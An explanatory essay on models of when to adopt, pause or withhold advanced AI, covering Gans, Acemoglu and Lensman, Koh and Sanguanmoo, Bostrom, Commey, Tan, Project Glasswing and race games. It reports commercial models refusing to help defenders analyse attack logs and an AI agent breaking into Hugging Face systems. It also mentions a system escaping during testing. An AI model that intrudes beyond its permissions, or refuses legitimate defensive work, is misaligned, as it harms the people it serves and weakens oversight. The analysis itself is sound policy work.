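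A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it after a disaster. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

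By the paper's formula, when the technology improves faster, the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of it. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should instead switch sooner when the technology improves faster.

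*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes a different assumption about learning. In its model, people can discover that an AI system is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans calls the alternative, in which researchers find the harm without any adoption, "lab learning".

An example with invented figures shows how much the best level of AI use depends on how we learn about the danger. Suppose that in each of two periods, full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 and, if the AI is harmful, damage of 30. Someone who will learn nothing should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one third. The table gives the best level of use in the first period for an optimist, who puts the chance of harm at 30%, and a pessimist, who puts it at 36%. It assumes that lab learning has a 50% chance of detecting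 harm if the AI is harmful, and that there is no discounting.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw the AI later? | Optimist's best level of use | Pessimist's best level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | No | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 58% | 44% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

If the AI can be withdrawn, even the pessimist should use it everywhere. At a 36% chance of harm, using it in the first period loses 0.8 on average, but society then knows whether it is harmful and can expect to gain 6.4 in the second. If the AI can't be withdrawn, learning through use makes the optimist more careful and the pessimist bolder, but if society learns in the lab instead, both should wait.

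Acemoglu and Lensman advise going slowly and Gans advises speeding up mostly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use a technology safely, and suggest experiments in a few sectors. They also favour rules that keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while leaving other sectors free to use it.

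Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for things that behave in much the same way after release, such as building materials. They are less reliable where people change their behaviour in response, as with social media. For misuse by hackers, laboratory tests and evidence from real use probably both matter, because testers can measure what a model is able to do but not how many criminals will choose to use it.

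Learning that one design is harmful is of limited use without a safer one to switch to, and by then the dominant design may be too far ahead to replace. He therefore also favours early public funding for several different approaches to AI, a form of staged purchase, even if the market concentrates on one.

### A speed limit that moves

In practice, people learn from waiting and from use at the same time, and some side effects become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. In their model, both greater scale and the passage of time can reveal whether the technology is good or bad.

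The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it may ignore part of the harm to others or collect an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. It can use taxes, subsidies, caps or any combination.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps the technology's expansion at the pace it would choose if it ran the project itself, using only its own information. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. For example, it might allow a new AI system in 20% of hospitals this year, then allow it in all of them next year if the results are good, or keep the cap at 20% if they are bad.

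Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path's value. They then prove that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the path only by going slower. Because the firm likes risk more than society does, anything that persuades it to hold back, such as worrying results that only it has seen, is an even stronger reason for society to want it to. If the hospital firm stops at 5%, the regulator would also prefer stopping to continuing if it knew what the firm knows.

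The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to the rule. A government might announce a strict cap and later prefer a different rule, and a firm that expects this may act to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible kind of firm and better against some. They prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst case, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same cap, so it can differ only in the payments to or from the firm below the cap. If those payments encourage the firm to continue towards the cap, the regulator would later want to flatten them so that a firm with bad news would be freer to stop.

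The guarantee holds only if the firm is less cautious than society. A more cautious firm might hold back a useful technology, and a cap wouldn't prevent that. The model also has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't try to say where the cap should be or how to enforce it. Still, their rule suits a regulator that can't tell whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are closer to the truth, because it allows some use so that society can learn from it and postpones the rest.

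### Should a pause come early or late?

Time can also make AI safer if researchers use it to develop protections. The value of a pause then depends partly on when their work is most productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan (not Joshua Gans), gives an exact condition for whether a pause of fixed length should come early or late.

In his model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. Danger comes both from running the current system and from advancing to a stronger one. During a pause the second kind stops but the first continues. Measured as *hazard*, a running total of the chance of catastrophe, a short pause saves per month

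m × A − w

where m is the knowledge a month of research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

Two things can favour a later pause. Stronger AI systems may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained early may lose value as the systems change. Waiting for better research leaves the intervening period unprotected, however, and the later pause takes place with a more dangerous system running. Gan's condition is that the later pause is better only if

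extra protection afterwards > protection lost in between + extra hazard during the pause

Suppose the hazard is 0.2 in the first half of development and 1.2 in the second. An early pause would cut the first by 50% and the second by 40%, because some of the knowledge would be out of date by then. A late pause would cut only the second, but by 60%. Waiting would therefore remove an extra (0.6 − 0.4) × 1.2 = 0.24 of hazard in the second half, but give up a reduction of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 in the first. If the early pause itself adds 0.01 of hazard and the late one adds 0.10, waiting also adds 0.09. The late pause is then better, because 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 is less than 0.24. If the late pause adds 0.20 instead, the total rises to 0.29 and the early pause is better.

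Gan applies the condition to the earlier 18-month scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. The pause lasts 12 months, and the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety.

| Research productivity by the end | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
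| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

In the top row, the chance of catastrophe falls 60 points, from 75% to 15%. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A year of concentrated safety research removes about 89% of that, leaving 0.149, and the pause itself adds only 0.011 because the first system is not very dangerous. The new total of 0.160 corresponds to a 15% chance.

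Starting late is clearly better only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it gains just three points or so over starting at once. Waiting too long is much worse. With the original assumptions, a short pause of this kind stops helping after month 16.7, because the system running by then is dangerous and little development remains for the pause to protect.

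A legal limit on danger narrows the choice further, since a pause can't undo a breach that has already happened. Under the bottom row's assumptions and a limit of 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. People would learn too little from an earlier pause to keep the final systems within the limit. At the scenario's main limit of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this type works. Gan also says nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

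### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts more weight on what researchers can learn from the finished system. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should often move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. For them, delay is expensive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would find ways to stop ageing. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone at once, raises life expectancy if

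(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That sum compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait. Each year of waiting costs a person roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying before the launch. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

best delay = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, the best delay is zero.

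| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short delay is enough.

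The argument for a late pause comes from a richer version of the model. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over to AGI. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. The best pause therefore often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach the windfall sooner.

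This is learning by doing, but researchers learn by building the system and don't have to release it. The plan therefore works only if they can keep the system contained while they study it. Bostrom's basic model places the whole risk of AI catastrophe at launch, while Gan's also includes the danger of running a powerful system during the pause. If a thief could steal the system's weights, or the system could escape during testing, reaching AGI quickly would lose some of the safety that the pause was meant to provide.

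Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have mostly attacked its assumption about whose interests count. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's forum discussion complained that its conclusions read as plain advice, though they hold only for someone who shares its assumptions. The critic added that those assumptions shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to people in distant centuries or other countries.

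Bostrom notes that the probability can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Other commenters have pointed out that, on that reading of the 97% figure, a plan certain to kill 97% of humanity would be acceptable under his simplest model if it gave the survivors 1,400 years each. Most people would reject such a plan, which suggests that they care about more than average life expectancy.

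The best launch date is later still if future generations count. In the table's case of a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the risk is still about 19% at the best launch date for existing people. Waiting another ten years would reduce it to about 6.5%. Many people alive today would die in those ten years, but anyone who gives much weight to the generations that extinction would prevent should want to wait. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left this perspective out and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The idea of a safety windfall doesn't depend on whose interests count, so it is probably more useful to someone planning a pause.

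### Was the 2023 pause letter premature?

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The laboratories went on training larger models.

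Koh and Sanguanmoo say that, with hindsight, the letter "seems premature". They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that building them has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. Bostrom lists pausing too early as one way a pause can backfire, because people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later.

The absence of harm can be weak evidence of safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without harm lower the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to only about 18%. A good outcome also doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026, three months before OpenAI released the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

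Their point about learning is stronger. Six months of waiting would have taught people almost nothing by itself. In the same example, the wait lowers the 20% to 19.6%. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". If some of that confidence can come only from building and studying stronger systems, developers might never meet this condition. An adaptive speed limit avoids this problem by allowing a limited step and making the next one depend on the results.

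Defenders of the letter can answer that it proposed more than waiting. People could have kept using GPT-4 and learning from it during the pause, while experts wrote the protocols. Some of that work, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which came out later that year, clearly didn't need a stronger model. But OpenAI wrote the framework without a pause, so defenders would have to show that six months without larger training runs would have produced better protocols or persuaded more companies to adopt them.

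The letter's supporters could also point to Gan's main scenario, in which the earliest pause is the best one. That result depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful. His scenario also begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering, which GPT-4 could not do, so research on GPT-4 during a 2023 pause would have had to remain useful for far more capable systems. If much of it had become outdated by then, a six-month pause would have been more useful later.

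## Does holding back a model keep a choice open when rivals can catch up?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is designed for a single firm with no rivals. Most AI developers have several, and one of them may release a similar model while a developer waits. Withholding a model's weights is therefore the clearest example of an expiring measure. A developer that publishes the weights can't withhold them later, but withholding them achieves less as other people obtain substitutes.

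The valley example can show how much a rival matters. Suppose that publishing the weights has the same payoffs as developing the valley, so that publishing now is worth 20 and waiting to learn more is worth 30. Now let r be the chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model during the wait. Society then gets the later gain of 60 or loss of 40 anyway, which averages 10, so

value of waiting = 30 × (1 − r) + 10 × r = 30 − 20r

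Waiting is better than publishing only if r is below one half. If the rival publishes first, the developer can still choose whether to publish, but the choice no longer makes much difference.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence. He compares four release policies:

- **Controlled access.** The laboratory keeps the weights and lets approved users reach the model through its servers.
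- **A defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model early, and the laboratory publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** The laboratory publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The laboratory publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards.

Three groups then use whatever models they can get. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes while the laboratory withholds its model. They might steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use what is free and easy. Distributed defenders, the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software, often can't get substitutes in the ways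 skilled attackers can.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). He sets λ at 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years, respectively.

| Time since the laboratory began withholding | Chance that skilled attackers still have no substitute | Chance that defenders still have no substitute |
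|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |

Given these percentages, publishing the weights after a year would raise skilled attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and defenders' chance by 50. At these rates, withholding delays defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at. Commey gets the same ordering when he adds up the time each group has the capability, discounting later years at 35%. If the weights are withheld, skilled attackers lose the equivalent of 0.77 years of access compared with immediate publication, and defenders lose 0.95.

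An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can slow defenders down. An AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. OpenAI later attributed the break-in mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacking model therefore had fewer restrictions than the commercial models the staff had tried to use. This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals delay defenders, but an operator of critical systems could reasonably arrange a fallback model in advance.

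### Why faster attackers don't justify release

Opportunistic attackers are the main reason to keep withholding the model. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so publishing the model would raise their chance of having it by nearly 100 percentage points after a year.

A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, skilled attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers. Publication adds 0.68 units to the attackers' expected capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders', even though the defenders would otherwise have waited much longer for a substitute.

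And publication is permanent. Suppose a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so withholding does nothing to stop it. By Commey's formula, publishing safeguarded weights is better only if

yearly protection + other yearly benefits − yearly extra misuse > ρ × permanent loss

where ρ is the discount rate. If publication brings 5 a year in protection, 3 a year in extra misuse and no other benefits, the left side is 2. At a 35% discount rate, publishing is better if the permanent loss is 4, because 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, but not if it is 10. So even if withholding doesn't affect the most dangerous adversary at all, it may still be right.

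Defenders may also be unable to use the models they can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its open model Kimi K3, which a national laboratory can afford but a small hospital probably can't. In Commey's model, if defenders and skilled attackers both need time to put published weights to use, immediate safeguarded release beats a defender-first window only if the defenders are ready sooner.

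Commey also scores all four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. With his starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, at −1.067, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. The large gap between safeguarded and minimally restricted weights comes partly from his assumption that removable safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work only 13% less effective.

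These inputs are all assumptions, including the rates at which people find substitutes. Commey doesn't recommend a 1.72-year window, and notes that the figure is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. When he tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

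The missing rates can't be inferred from the measured lag between closed and open models, which most estimates put at a few months. The lag shows when a comparable model becomes available to download, but a skilled attacker may have stolen one earlier, and a defender may take much longer to start using one.

### How likely is a useful head start?

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years.

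The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if the window never ended. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window ends.

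Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2 per year, while λ is 0.95 and the window lasts half a year. The chance that defenders finish before attackers is 2/2.95 = 68%, and the chance that at least one side finishes within the window is 1 − e^(−1.475) = 77%, so the chance of a useful head start is about 52%. There is also a 25% chance that the attackers finish first and a 23% chance that the public release comes before either side has finished. With Commey's starting value of 2.5 for μ, the chance of a useful head start would rise to 60%.

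| Defenders' average time to deploy | 6-month window | 1-year window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance from 52% to 64%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74%. With these figures, a funder who could do either should help defenders work faster, which also doesn't make everyone else wait. If attackers needed only six months on average, the 52% would fall to 43%.

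The calculation treats all defenders as one typical deployment. A window could work for every large bank but fail for most water companies, so its value also depends on who gets the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but, instead of releasing it to the public, gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The programme began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in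 over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

The laboratory in Commey's model publishes the weights when the window ends. Anthropic instead intended to offer models of this class to the public through its own servers once it had strong enough safeguards.

Some of the partners fixed flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers.

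Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

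The share patched doubled, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled. These totals include flaws that other Claude models found. Some patches probably go uncounted, since maintainers don't always announce them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, even though many users may not have installed it.

If the reports were three months old on average in November, the 12% that were fixed would imply, roughly, that maintainers patch at a rate of about 0.5 a year. That is the rate in the top row of the previous table, where a six-month head start protects a typical project in time in only 18% of cases. The true rate may be higher because of the uncounted patches.

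Fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By contrast, businesses using a weaker public Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. A funder preparing for another defender-first window should therefore pay in advance for people to check reports and write patches. If the money arrives with the model, much of the window will pass while projects find staff.

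The length of the head start depends on what an attacker needed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

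Anthropic still had a lead, though. The institute, known as AISI, later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 out of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a harder range that no model had finished before. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had vetted.

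Anthropic itself released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). A week earlier, the company had said it had not yet developed the safeguards such a release would need. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners at first. *Behold Mythos!* describes that model as not designed to be safe for general use.

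| What an attacker would need | First model | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A way around another company's safeguards | GPT-5.5 | 4 weeks at most |
| A way around Anthropic's public safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 9 weeks |
| A model to run without any company's control | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |

The figure in the last row comes from Fasano and colleagues and covers only the ability to build complete attack tools. Still, the differences between the rows suggest that keeping the weights private continued to restrict attackers after similar models were on sale.

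Because Anthropic kept the weights, access to its models could also be stopped after release. In mid-June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Whether or not the restriction was wise, officials could impose and then reverse it because the models ran on Anthropic's servers.

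Anthropic supplied most of the figures on what defenders achieved, and it had both commercial and safety reasons to restrict the model. Commey notes that controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription income and keeps users dependent on it, whether or not it gives defenders a head start. Commercial motives can also lead a company to release a model, as when it publishes weights to weaken a competitor and misuse harms other people.

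### A race in which a larger danger changes nothing

Anthropic could probably wait nine weeks because a company can come second in the market for AI models without losing everything. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to AGI in which whoever comes second loses almost everything.

He assumes two equally matched rivals. The first to deploy AGI spends I and, if the AGI is safe, gets nearly all of its value, V. The other gets a small share, S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The chance that it is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. The expected payoffs are

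leader = (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × πV − (1 − π) × D

A player deploys when leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Each player is therefore willing to deploy once

V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose AGI is worth 30, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. Suppose also that each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe and that the follower gets no share of AGI's value. Leading is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and following is worth −20, so both players want to lead, even though each would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, leading is worth −186 and following −200, so leading is still better by 14.

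| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Value of AGI at which a player deploys | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which both players together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the deployment value and the leader's break-even value the "suicide region". This range widens as the size of the catastrophe increases, because the break-even value rises while the deployment value stays the same.

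A larger possible loss gives a single decision-maker a reason to wait, but in Tan's race, waiting doesn't protect a player from the rival's mistake. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

A larger catastrophe can speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player puts the chance of a safe result at 80% if it deploys and 70% if its rival does. If a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, deploying first seems to prevent 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of expected harm, which offsets the whole cost of deployment. The player would deploy at any positive value of V. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival was more careful would hold back longer.

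The cancellation depends on the rival being about to deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that when one player holds back, the other takes another year and its system has a 90% chance of being safe. With a catastrophe cost of 100, following is then worth −10 and leading −6, so the player would still rather lead. With a cost of 1,000, following is worth −100 and leading −186, so the player should wait. The size of the danger therefore matters again when one side's restraint gives the other time to be careful. Tan also derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and leaves it to later research to value the option to wait.

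### What could slow such a race?

Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. He proposes making the leader liable for an unsafe deployment. The loss then no longer cancels out, because the follower doesn't pay it. In his formula, if the leader's liability is 2D, twice what each player would lose in a catastrophe, the leader waits until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. In the example where each player would lose 100, that liability is 200.

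No company could pay such a sum after a global catastrophe, or set it aside beforehand. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit a smaller amount before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit could be smaller because they would lose it whether or not any harm followed. In the example, a certain loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 200. Even a smaller deposit would delay deployment somewhat, though a player that expects to lose its sovereignty by coming second might still forfeit the deposit.

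Sharing the prize reduces the cost of coming second. Tan's formula for the share that would make the players wait long enough is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, this is 20 / 50 = 40%. The 20% share in MacAskill and Moorhouse's power-sharing agreement would raise the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to only about 21, when 62.5 is needed. An equal split would remove the incentive to hurry.

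Inspections would help if they showed that the rival was years away, because the leader could take its time. But if they showed that the rival was about to deploy, the leader might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

He also expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race by itself, because a higher estimate of D doesn't affect when players deploy. The disaster would help only if it led governments to adopt liability or sharing rules. A government that plans to act after such a disaster should therefore draft those rules beforehand.

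### When is mutual restraint stable?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about large risks. In its model, two countries each choose between developing AGI carefully and accelerating. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of succeeding first.

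Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| This country is careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| This country accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival is careful, accelerating is worthwhile only when c is below 16. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

When the harm from accelerating is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 30, neither country gains by accelerating first, so large enough harm can support restraint.

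But if the rival accelerates, the country should accelerate too, whatever the value of c, because it incurs c either way. The same cancellation occurs in Tan's model. When the danger is large, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Tan argues that his model describes a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it starts.

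Other work also finds room for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race a "trust dilemma", in which states would prefer to cooperate if they could rely on each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. If these papers are right, ways for countries to check on each other are expiring measures, because they do the most good before either side concludes that the other is racing.

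Abraham and colleagues also let the countries collect income from AI while they wait for AGI to arrive. If each has to choose one approach for the whole race, restraint is stable when

a/(1 − a) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < extra income per round from being careful

where a is the chance that AGI arrives in any round. At a cost of 10, being careful must bring in at least 0.67 more per round if a is 10%, and at least 6 more if it is 50%. Restraint is then harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. At a cost of 30 the effect reverses. Restraint survives even if accelerating brings in up to 1.6 more per round when a is 10%, and up to 14 more when it is 50%. So an approaching AGI makes an agreement more fragile if countries think the danger is small, and more stable if they think it is large.

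Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, and note that changing this assumption could change each country's choice. In the example, a careful country facing a rival that accelerates would stay careful if joining in raised the expected loss by more than 16. Only the danger it adds by joining would affect this choice, because the rest is present either way. A government deciding whether to join a race should therefore try to estimate how much danger its own participation would add, since a better estimate of the total might not change its decision.

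## Should governments regulate now, wait, or build the capacity to act?

The liability rules, deposits and inspections that might slow a race all require government action. A law can be hard to reverse, so a legislature, like the planner in the valley, must choose whether to commit now or wait and learn more. Policy writers have used option theory to argue for regulating now, for waiting, and for building up a government's powers before deciding how to use them.

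### Opposite advice from one theory

Rinehart (2025) argues for delay in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. He compares a regulator, which can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more, to a company with a real option. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, and that loss should count against the rule. Rinehart thinks a widening gap between AI and slower-moving law, a common complaint, is often a reason to wait, because nobody yet knows where the problems will appear.

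Waiting is most attractive if the government can still deal with harm in the meantime, and Rinehart thinks it can. It already has consumer-protection powers, product recalls and court rulings on discrimination by algorithms, and he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. But his argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a bad law is difficult to repeal. If lawmakers could repeal it a month later without lasting harm, passing it would not reduce their options.

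Gibson and Tang (2025) use the same theory in their Harvard working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, to argue that policymakers should err on the side of caution because AI might do near-existential harm. They treat a regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A legislature that can easily abandon a rule needs less evidence before adopting it, just as the planner who could restore the valley for 12 was right to develop it at once. This works only if somebody monitors the rule and is willing to reopen the decision.

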